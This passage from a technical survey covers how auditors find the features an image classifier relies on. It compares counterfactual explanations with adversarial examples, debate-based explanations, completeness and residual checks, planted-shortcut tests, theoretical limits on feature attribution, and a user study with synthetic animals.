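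Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Most attacks make small changes to many input variables, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few. Altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a realistic alternative.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. They cite research in which changing a single pixel usually made a network misclassify an image. People can see that change, and it could hardly involve fewer inputs, but it explains nothing. Networks can also still misclassify adversarial images after they have been printed and photographed, so such images are possible in the real world.

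Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what their inputs mean to people. A loan applicant understands "income", but knowing how red one pixel is doesn't help a person understand why a network labels an image "building". They suggest searching over hidden units with known meanings instead. In their hypothetical example, a network would have changed its label from "building" to "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. StylEx's style coordinates and the concepts in a sparse autoencoder are attempts to supply such units.

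Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that attacks also exist for meaningful inputs. For example, a loan applicant might trick a lender's model by claiming to own two more pets. Freiesleben's own definition requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. If a digit classifier were always right, then of all the images it labels as a 9, the one closest to a given 3 would really be a 9, so it would be a counterfactual but not an attack. Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original, whereas an attack only has to be close enough.

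An auditor can learn from an image even if the classifier mislabels it. If someone covers the heron's beak and the detector outputs "no bird", the output is wrong, but the auditor can clearly see why it changed. Browne and Swift's distinction is therefore more useful for finding features, while Freiesleben's identifies decisions that need fixing. Freiesleben's requirement of closeness also helps keep irrelevant features off the list of those the classifier relies on. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's gender along with income, gender may look like a cause even if the model ignores it.

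### When attacks and explanations give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the answers that attacks and explanations produce. For a linear score f with weights w, Wachter's search with squared Euclidean distance gives the change

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ),

where s is the target score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In this version, λ multiplies the distance instead of the error. DeepFool, an attack that steps straight towards the decision boundary, gives

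δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

With a target score of 0, the two formulas agree as λ approaches 0. For the loan applicant, both then give (0.585, 0.195, 0.098). Another attack, by Carlini and Wagner, gives the same answer with a suitable setting.

Pawelczyk and colleagues state the condition for agreement as λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), which appears to be a mistake. By their own formula, that value would raise the applicant's score from −2 to only about −0.2. The basic result still holds, because a small enough λ makes the two answers arbitrarily close.

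For other settings, there are proven upper bounds on the distance between the explanation and the attack. The bounds are tighter for inputs near the decision boundary and looser where the classifier's score changes steeply. In tests on income, bail and credit datasets, the distance never exceeded its bound, although the bounds for the income data were fairly loose.

The comparison also included methods that search the latent space of a generative model. C-CHVAE does this to produce counterfactuals, and NAE does it to produce attacks. The two solve the same problem if they use the same generator and all features are free to change. The table shows how closely pairs of methods agreed on which features to change most, for neural networks trained on two of the datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means both methods put the features in the same order.

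| Explanation | Attack | Bail data | Income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Wachter's search | NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A method's purpose therefore mattered less than whether it changed the inputs directly or through a generator. An auditor who switches from a direct search to a generator should expect a different ranking of features, even for the same classifier and input. These tests used tables with named columns, so they do not show how large the difference would be for photographs.

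### Making the change visible

One way to get visible changes is to train the classifier to resist invisible ones. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. It solves

min over θ: E[max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, t)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, S is the set of allowed changes, and L is the error on the altered image when the correct label is t.

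Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, added a training penalty inspired by a mathematical limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Attacks on the resulting networks altered recognisable textures and structures. In one case, a network had not labelled a cat as a tabby, and Woods and colleagues concluded from the altered image that the cat's stripes and whiskers had too little contrast. In another, the network mistook a tightly cropped terrier for a lighter, apparently because of the pattern on the clothing behind the dog. The altered areas often differed from those that a heatmap highlighted.

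The interpretation of the terrier is plausible, but it is based on one photograph. An auditor could test it by replacing the clothing in many photographs and checking whether the score for "lighter" falls.

Robustness also reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of the networks trained by Woods and colleagues was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for another team's adversarially trained network. Their network was the more accurate one only when attacks changed the images by more than 0.013, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. A change of 0.013 is generally still invisible.

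The larger problem for an auditor is that the robust network is a different classifier. Training it to resist certain patterns changes which features it relies on, so explanations of it may not apply to the original classifier.

Diffusion models can filter the change without retraining the classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) uses the classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards an image of the new class. It keeps the parts of the gradient that roughly agree with the diffusion model's own direction towards that class and discards the rest as probably adversarial. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses a heatmap to choose which region to change, restricts the attack to that region, and uses a diffusion model to make the result realistic.

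These filters can remove features that the classifier uses. If a bird detector relies on faint noise from a particular camera, the diffusion model may replace that noise with a beak. Filters can also add features that the classifier ignores, such as feathers and legs to make a bird with a beak look realistic.

### Explanation by debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018) describes an early experiment with handwritten digits. Two agents each committed to a label, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge. The judge was a network trained to classify digits from a few pixels. Neither agent could lie about a pixel, but a dishonest one could choose pixels that misled the judge.

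Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, adapted the idea to explain an existing classifier. Their players argue with features instead of pixels:

1. The method converts the classifier's internal features into a codebook, a fixed set of numbered patterns.
2. It trains a stand-in classifier to reproduce the original decisions from these patterns.
3. It trains two players to choose patterns from the image in turn. One player supports the decision, and the other opposes it.
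4. It highlights the region of the image that corresponds to each chosen pattern.

In their illustration, the classifier has labelled an image "cat". The supporter points to the ears, and the opponent replies that the fur could belong to a dog. The supporter then points to the eyes, and the opponent to the forehead and nose.

After each pair of arguments, the method masks all other patterns and checks the stand-in's confidence in "cat". If the confidence stays within a threshold of its original value, the supporter gains a point and the opponent loses one. Otherwise, the opponent gains the point. At the end, the method keeps only the patterns the players named, and a player gains one more point if the stand-in's decision matches only that player's claim. In the cat example, the supporter wins both rounds and the final point, so the scores are 3 and −3.

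This scoring gives the supporter little incentive to name redundant features. For a heron in a pond, the beak alone may keep the detector's confidence high. Training also encourages each player to make arguments that resemble one another and differ from the opponent's, so once the supporter has named the beak, it has even less incentive to name the water.

The opponent might mention the water instead. Kori and colleagues expect the supporter to choose features specific to one class and the opponent to choose features that several classes share. Water also appears in photographs without birds, so it is a natural argument for "no bird". If players behave this way, a debate could help find shortcuts.

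On a dataset of geometric shapes, the debates scored 0.55 for "completeness" with four steps, 0.80 with six and 0.85 with ten. In this line of work, "completeness" means sufficiency, or that the named features are enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions.

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) train a separate agent, with its own codebook, for each class. The agents for the two highest-scoring classes debate each image, and each decides whether the other's arguments count for or against the classification. The paper compares this to two people choosing a pizzeria, where pineapple puts one off but attracts the other. The debate ends when the agents agree or their arguments become too repetitive.

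On photographs of animals and human faces, these debates matched the classifiers more faithfully than conventional explanation methods did. The team also tested "biased" classifiers, trained after randomly switching 10% of the labels. Random switching does not tie the labels to a particular feature, so this experiment cannot show whether a debate would uncover a shortcut.

Redundant features remain a problem in the newer method. An agent scores an opponent's argument by how much it changes the agent's confidence, given everything already said. If either the beak or the water is enough for the prediction, and the beak has already come up, the water doesn't change the agent's confidence and gets a strength of zero. Restricting the debate to two classes can also leave out features that separate the predicted class from all the others.

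Both methods explain a stand-in for the classifier. Freiesleben considers this risky because the stand-in may not be faithful enough. Suppose beaks and water appear together in every training photograph. A stand-in that used only beaks could match every decision of a detector that used only water. Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with OCEAN, a classifier in which agents reach a decision by choosing visual symbols together. But OCEAN cannot explain a classifier that is already in use.

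Debates could also help build a global list of features. Because the 2022 method uses the same codebook for every image, an auditor could run it on thousands of images and count how often each pattern appears. The auditor would still have to work out what the patterns mean, and Kori and colleagues acknowledge that some may mean nothing to people.

### What one run shows and leaves out

The table compares adversarial methods with the main kinds of global method. The resource requirements come from different studies, so they indicate only the type of work involved.

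| Method | Features shown per run | Access needed | Cost | Typical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-change search | from one feature to every pixel, for one input | gradient, or many scored queries | one search per input | features that matter only for other inputs |
| Search on a robust classifier | visible changes to one image | permission to retrain the classifier | adversarial training, often with lower accuracy | fragile patterns that the original used |
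| Search with a diffusion filter | realistic changes to one image, often several together | gradient | image generation for every input | patterns that the filter removes |
| Visual debate | two per step, for one image | internal features | training a codebook, a stand-in and players | redundant features, and details lost in the codebook |
| StylEx | a ranked list, often about ten | gradient | training a generator for each classifier | details that the generator cannot draw, and redundant features |
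| DISSECT | a number set in advance | gradient | training a generator, and again for each new number | features beyond that number |
| Concepts from activations | from a few to thousands | internal activations | decomposing activations, then testing the concepts | rare features, and features merged into one concept |
| SAIA | one description, which may include several features | scores | about $3 for ten rounds | a second feature when either is enough |

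A smallest-change search explains one decision with the least effort, but an auditor has to repeat it for every input and then work out which changes represent the same feature. When the inputs are named columns, the auditor can count how often each one changes, but in photographs two pixel patterns may look unrelated even if they affect the classifier in the same way. Methods such as StylEx take more effort at the start but avoid this problem by making the same change to many images.

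For classifiers small enough for a logic solver to handle, a full set of counterexamples determines the global explanations. A gradient search can't guarantee a full set, because there is no way to tell from the search whether it has found every possible change.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial search can find predictive patterns that realistic generators tend to remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly altered a photograph of a dog, for example, so that a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A new network trained on these photographs, whose labels looked wrong to a person, classified ordinary photographs far more accurately than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the correct labels of real photographs.

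The experiment shows that invisible patterns can be real features, so a list of only visible ones may be incomplete. Some adversarial examples may not exploit such patterns, however. Freiesleben describes several competing explanations, including that networks respond too linearly to their inputs and that attacks exploit regions just outside the real data.

Global methods produce findings that are easier for an auditor to act on than those of adversarial attacks. An auditor who learns that a bird detector relies on water can collect photographs of birds on land and retrain it. An attack on one photograph produces an unnamed pattern, which may combine several features and may not affect any other photograph.

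Most ordinary image classifiers can be fooled by an invisible change to almost any photograph, so finding such a change does not prove that the list lacks a feature. The auditor can add the same pattern to many other photographs and compare its effect with that of random noise of the same strength. If the pattern consistently moves the logit in one direction and the noise does not, the pattern belongs on the list, even if nobody can describe it.

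## Checking what the list has missed

By this stage, the auditor has a list of features and has confirmed by experiment that each one affects the classifier's output. The list is sufficient if changing its features is enough to change the classifier's decisions, and complete if it contains every feature the classifier relies on. The auditor can test sufficiency by editing the listed features and checking whether the decisions change. Completeness is harder to establish because the classifier may also rely on features that nobody has thought of.

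Either a beak or water is enough for the bird detector to report a bird. If it is tested on photographs of empty lawns and of herons on lawns, adding or removing a beak flips every decision, so a list containing only "beak" is sufficient for these photographs. But the list misses water, even though adding a pond to an empty lawn would also flip the decision. StylEx could have missed features in the same way, despite its 100% flip rate on retinal photographs.

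For an ordinary image classifier, no experiment can prove that a list is complete, but an auditor can run checks that expose an incomplete list or put an upper limit on how much it is likely to have missed.

### The concept completeness score

The quickest check applies to concepts taken from a classifier's activations. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the classifier's accuracy survives when only the listed concepts are available:

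1. For each part of an image, they measure how closely the activations match each concept, and set weak matches to zero.
2. They train a small network to rebuild the activations from these numbers alone.
3. They run the rest of the classifier on the rebuilt activations and record its accuracy.

The score is

η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance).

Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 90%, chance is 50%, and accuracy with the rebuilt activations is 82%. The score is then (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8.

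A low score shows that something is missing, but not how much. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of yes-or-no features present is odd or even. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the output. With ten such features, a list containing nine of them would still score zero. A low score can also mean that the small network was poorly trained.

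Despite its name, the score measures sufficiency, so a list can score 1 and still omit features the classifier relies on. If every photograph with a beak also shows water, and no other photograph does, the beak alone can recover all of the detector's accuracy, even if the detector also relies on water. A rare feature also has little effect on the score. Suppose the classifier in the example relies on a watermark that appears in 0.5% of the images. Leaving the watermark off an otherwise complete list lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the score can still be about 0.99.

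The formula also compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the classifier's decisions. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of the images if they get different images wrong. An auditor should also count how often the rebuilt activations lead to the original decision.

### Holding the listed features fixed

A more direct check is to hold the listed features fixed, vary everything else, and measure how much the output still moves. The share of the variation that remains is

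R = E[Var(f | listed features)] / Var(f),

where f is the logit. The numerator is the variance that remains when the listed features are fixed, averaged over their possible values.

Suppose beaks and water each appear in half of the photographs, independently, and the list contains only "beak". The logits from the two versions of the bird detector then give these results.

| | Cues add up | Either cue is enough |
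|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the logit | 8 | 6.75 |
| Variance left when a beak is present | 4 | 0 |
| Variance left when no beak is present | 4 | 9 |
| Residual, R | 50% | 67% |

If either of two features is enough for the classifier to recognize a bird, and only the beak is on the list, an auditor who tests only photographs with beaks will find no residual and may conclude that the list is complete. The missing feature affects the output only when the beak is absent. Auditors should therefore fix the listed features at several combinations of values, including one in which they are all absent.

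An auditor who has an image generator can keep the listed coordinates fixed and draw the others at random. Otherwise, the auditor can cut out a bird and paste it onto many backgrounds, as Alavi did. The photographs that produce the largest unexplained changes in the classifier's output are the best place to look for the missing feature.

Some of the residual will come from the editing itself, so the auditor needs null edits for comparison. An edit can also fail to change anything. When Alavi used a generative editor to replace backgrounds, an automatic check accepted many of the results, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. A small residual could then result from failed edits, so it would be weak evidence about the classifier.

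Averages can hide rare features, so the auditor should also look at the largest changes. If none of 600 random photographs shows an unexplained change, such changes could still occur in up to about 0.5% of photographs. This is the standard 95% upper limit, which is 3 divided by the number of photographs checked.

### Planting features to measure what a method finds

The residual can show that something is missing, but not how often a search method misses features. Researchers measure that by planting features in a test classifier and counting how many the method recovers.

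The first step is to confirm that the classifier learned the planted feature. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. To test the network, they added the tag to untagged X-rays that it had not labeled "pre-puberty" and counted how many switched to that label. They treated a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched. For comparison, they used "normal" networks, for which fewer than 10% switched with any of the signals they tested.

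This check also works when either of two planted features is enough to produce the label. Images that already contain the other feature will usually have that label, so the check does not count them.

One planted feature is not enough for a test of completeness, because a method that always stops after its first discovery would get a perfect score. The planted set should include:

- pairs in which either feature is enough, since SAIA found both features in only one of five such detectors;
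- pairs in which both features are necessary;
- weak, rare and barely visible features, as well as obvious ones;
- features that appear in the images but that the classifier ignores, to measure false alarms.

The person running the method should not know which features were planted or how many. In DISSECT, the researchers chose the number of outputs to suit the features they had planted.

Suppose a method recovers 8 of 10 planted features and finds 12 others in the same classifier. A recovery rate of 80% would imply that the classifier relies on about 15 unplanted features, since 12 is 80% of 15. But 10 planted features is a small sample, and recovering 8 of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The estimate also assumes that unplanted features are as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers usually plant features that they can name, switch on and off, and tie closely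 to a label, whereas a real classifier may rely on something like a slight colour cast, which varies continuously and has no obvious name.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues show how much prior knowledge can matter. They planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. When they knew about the tag and examined images containing it, heatmaps of the hand X-rays matched the ideal map fairly well, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. But maps for networks that did not use the tag also highlighted it, with a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three datasets.

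They then examined images without the tag, as someone unaware of it might, and concluded that the heatmaps didn't reveal the network's reliance on it. The evidence is clearest for one of the four heatmap methods, whose maps for the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods produced maps that differed more, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. However, an auditor wouldn't have a normal network for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

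TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. Its scores for other concepts showed no significant sign of a problem.

In a further study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. Among people who had not been warned about such signals, it fell to 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV's results rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

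*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations of this general kind may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps to reveal the different ways a classifier reaches its decisions. They used nine versions of five datasets. Eight versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and at least one class in each had a shortcut that matched the label 98% of the time. The goal was to sort the images by the shortcut's value, so that other methods could use the groups to correct the classifier.

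| Images | Shortcut | Versions with usable groups | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn squares | background brightness | 2 of 2 | 81.8% |
| Smiling faces | opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20.0% |
| Blond hair | gender | 0 of 2 | none usable |
| Tissue slides | colour cast from the hospital | 1 of 2 | 64.5% |
| Ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63.4% |

SpRAy worked well only when the shortcut was simple and obvious. In the worst group, only 6 of the 30 images it selected belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers, who already knew the shortcut, had to draw most of the groups by hand. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

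SpRAy also grouped some tissue slides by a black bar across the image, and some faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as distractions from the intended shortcuts. An auditor should treat them as candidate shortcuts, because both may have correlated with the labels by chance in such small datasets. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifiers relied on them.

Correcting a classifier with poorly identified groups can make it less accurate. On the follicle images, one correction method raised average accuracy across the groups from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used SpRAy's. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not need groups. It generates counterfactuals and has a teacher judge whether the correct label has really changed. It had the highest average group accuracy on six of the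 nine versions, and raised that accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on one version of the squares. Bender helped develop this method. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor would not normally have, so a human expert would have to take its place.

More recent evidence for automatic discovery is better. Alavi compared images that a network misclassified or was unsure about with images that it classified correctly and confidently. A language model turned the differences into hypotheses, which the system then tested by editing images. Without a list of suspected features, the system identified background and watermark in bird photographs, background and a nearby object in car photographs, and gender in a hair-colour classifier. Under a scoring rule set in advance, it succeeded on four of five datasets with lenient matching and two with strict matching, although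 most of the strict failures were over plurals. These are mostly well-known test datasets with obvious shortcuts, so the results may not carry over to subtler shortcuts.

### When one shortcut covers for another

A search can also stop too early because the first shortcut it finds compensates for the next. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022, a different team from SAIA's) studied this with UrbanCars, a dataset in which the classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. In each class, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95% of them.

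The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues pointed to the wrong class. The last three rows are for a method that trains on equal numbers of images from each labelled group.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced using background labels | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced using object labels | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
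| Balanced using both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

In the standard network, the losses from each misleading cue alone added up to 26.5 points, but the loss when both misled was 69.2 points, because the network could no longer rely on one cue when the other misled. Suppressing the background shortcut more than tripled the loss from a misleading object, and suppressing the object shortcut nearly quadrupled the loss from a misleading background. Balancing both cues nearly eliminated the losses, but it left few images to train on, and accuracy on the ordinary mix of images fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

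Li and colleagues interpret the larger losses as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. That may be right, but the losses could also grow if the remaining shortcut kept the same weight and the other shortcut no longer outweighed it, as in Alavi's watermarked bird photographs. An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by measuring how much changing the remaining shortcut moves the logit, both before and after the repair.

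Removing the known shortcuts does not protect against the unknown ones. In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi trained the network to ignore four. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on images in which only the other four were misleading.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of the training photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test photographs reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The standard test could not have revealed the shortcut, because none of its carton photographs has the watermark.

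According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, tests of repaired models have the same weakness. They mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it now uses features that matter for the task.

### Two theoretical limits

Two mathematical results are sometimes taken to mean that a search for every feature is hopeless, but both are narrower than that.

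The first concerns methods that learn separate features from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose the visibility of the beak, b, and of the water, w, vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Now define

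u = (b + w)/√2 and v = (b − w)/√2.

These two mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The images are identical under either description, so we can't tell from them whether the underlying features are b and w or u and v. As Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains, a representation that separates the features under one description must mix them under the other.

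Access to the classifier helps separate features, but does not guarantee that they will be separated. If the detector's logit is b + w, it depends only on u, so a generator trained on this detector may still combine the beak and water in one coordinate. Holding that coordinate fixed would leave no residual, so the residual test would not reveal the mixture.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that an unsupervised method will separate the features. A method may still succeed with suitable assumptions, such as NMF's requirement that concepts combine only by addition. An auditor who sees a beak and water changing together can also edit each one separately.

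The second result concerns feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for a decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs. The paper calls this property "completeness", but it does not mean the method finds every feature. The paper also assumes that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

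Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and attributions are calculated by comparing each applicant with someone who has no income. One model outputs 0 for incomes below £20,000 and 1 for all others. An applicant with £50,000 gets an attribution of 1, although a raise or pay cut of £5,000 wouldn't change the output. Another model outputs 0 for both the applicant and the person with no income, but its output rises steeply just above £50,000. The applicant's attribution is then 0, although a small raise would change the output.

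Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any moderately flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Any test that uses only these scores to decide how a model responds to changes near a given input must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case. Sensitivity is the share of real effects that the test detects, and specificity is the share of absent effects that it correctly reports as absent. A test that detects 70% of real effects could therefore raise a false alarm for at least 70% of absent ones, which is no better than guessing.

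The team also tested trained networks, because a worst-case theorem does not show that attributions fail on typical models. On eight standard datasets, SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, were close to chance at identifying which features affected the output near a given input, and in which direction. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data but were also close to chance on images.

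The theorem does not apply to linear models, and gradients remain reliable for extremely small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the most obvious alternative, repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model, which the theorem does not rule out. The residual test and the editing tests work this way, so the theorem does not undermine them.

### When to stop and what to report

An auditor can reasonably stop searching when three conditions hold on images that played no part in the search:

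1. With the listed features held at various combinations of values, no other available edit moves the logit more than null edits do.
2. The search method recovers planted features of the kinds that matter for this classifier, including pairs in which either feature is enough.
3. A second method with different blind spots, such as adversarial search after a generator, adds no feature that passes an editing test.

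Counting changed decisions can miss redundant shortcuts, as it did in Alavi's test with eight of them, so the first condition uses the logit. In the same paper's linear model, searching until no edit moves the logit more than null edits do will find every shortcut the model uses, if the available edits cover them all.

If time or money runs out first, the auditor should report the list as partial. Either way, the report should state the images and edits used, the effect of each listed feature, the residual beside the figure for null edits, and the planted features the method missed. For the bird detector, a summary might read: "The detector relies on beaks and water. On 600 photographs from the training source, all other edits combined account for 9% of the variation in the logit, compared with 3% for null edits. The search found 8 of 10 planted features and missed two faint textures."

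Alavi also shows how to turn such tests into a limit on future errors. Apart from allowances for sampling, the limit is

error on ordinary images + largest share of decisions changed by any type of edit / (1 − d),

where d is an upper estimate of the share of accepted edits that damaged the object itself. In tests on new bird photographs, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. It covers only the types of edit that the auditor tested, applied one at a time, so it says nothing about an undiscovered feature.

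The report should also identify the exact version of the classifier, because retraining can change what it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two credit agencies nearly always agree, a model may rely mostly on the first before retraining and mostly on the second afterwards, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking will then change too, unless it leaves the two agencies unranked.

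## What users learn from the explanations and how complete they think them

Even if an auditor's report lists the right features and describes its gaps, a reader may miss a feature that matters or assume the list is complete. Few user studies test for either mistake. Many instead measure whether people like an explanation or, as in StylEx's test, whether they can recognise an attribute when they see it again.

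Testing for these mistakes requires a classifier whose features are known and participants with no expectations about the images. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, met both conditions by inventing two kinds of animal.

### The Two4Two animals

Their dataset, Two4Two, consists of computer-drawn animals made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always stays in the same extended position, while the other slides along the spine. If the sliding legs are towards the middle of the body, the animal is a "Peeky". If they are further out, it is a "Stretchy". On a scale from 0 to 1, leg positions between 0.48 and 0.52 are equally common in both, so the legs can't be used to tell the two apart in that range.

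The team added two more cues. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps where the legs do not. The blocks were mostly cubes in clear Peekies and mostly round in clear Stretchies, but their shape was random in the ambiguous range. Shape therefore adds nothing to what the legs already show, although a network may still learn to use it. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

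The trained network was right 96.7% of the time. To find out what it relied on, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and compared the outputs.

| Attribute | Decisions changed | Median size of logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
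| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit change that a straight line can predict from the change in the attribute. Bending and rotation change the logit slightly more than block shape does. But rounder blocks tend to push the logit in one direction, while bending raises it in some images and lowers it in others. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

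A rule that counted any logit change above 0.5 would have listed all six attributes. However, R² can miss a feature that raises the logit when changed in either direction, as leaf colour did in the AttFind example, because R² can be near zero for such a feature.

### Three explanations of the same network

Each participant saw one of three explanations. The simplest was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted using only the network's output logit, from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other.

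The second consisted of counterfactuals, with each row showing one animal changing step by step as the logit rose. The network was invertible, so running it backwards turns its internal features z into the image they came from. Its logit is w · z + b, so adding αw to z changes the logit by α(w · w), and running the network backwards from there gives the altered image. This avoids a separate generator that might leave out details the classifier uses.

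The third explanation showed concepts taken from the network's activations with an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' method. Each concept appeared as five images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The researchers analysed data from 192 of the 240 people who finished, excluding those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. All participants had an academic degree, had passed comprehension tests and earned £0.40 for each correct answer, so they were probably more careful than the average reader of an audit. The table gives the share of correct answers.

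| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

On this measure, there was no statistically significant overall difference (p = 0.44) between counterfactuals and the grid, a simpler method that sorts pictures by score.

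The table gives a range for the share of participants who marked all three relevant features, which the average does not show. With counterfactuals, nobody missed the legs, 17.7% missed colour and 9.7% missed shape, so between 73% and 82% marked all three. The same calculation gives between 38% and 59% for the grid. The share was therefore at least 13 percentage points higher with counterfactuals in this sample, although with groups of 62 and 71 people, chance could have affected the difference.

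Even those figures overstate how much the explanations reveal to users, because the questionnaire named the five attributes. Someone reading about an unfamiliar classifier would also have to think of "block shape" as a possible attribute.

### Why counterfactuals revealed the colour and misled about the background

In the grid, both animals appear in every colour, and colour only tends to differ between them. Many participants expected a relevant feature to hold in every image, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour cue. One argued that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal changes colour as the logit rises, so participants don't have to estimate a tendency across 50 pictures.

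Participants had trouble judging the background because the counterfactuals changed it slightly. A second network was trained to measure the attributes. By its measurements, the background value varied by 0.045 on average along a row, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 29 reported no change in the background and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change. Of these, 12 concluded that the network used the background, and the other nine thought the change was too small to matter.

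The visible size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Along the rows, block shape varied more than colour (0.624 against 0.440), although the network relied more on colour. The rule the 12 applied was still reasonable, since a counterfactual is supposed to change only what matters. An auditor who shows people generated pictures should expect similar mistakes, especially when one coordinate changes several things at once.

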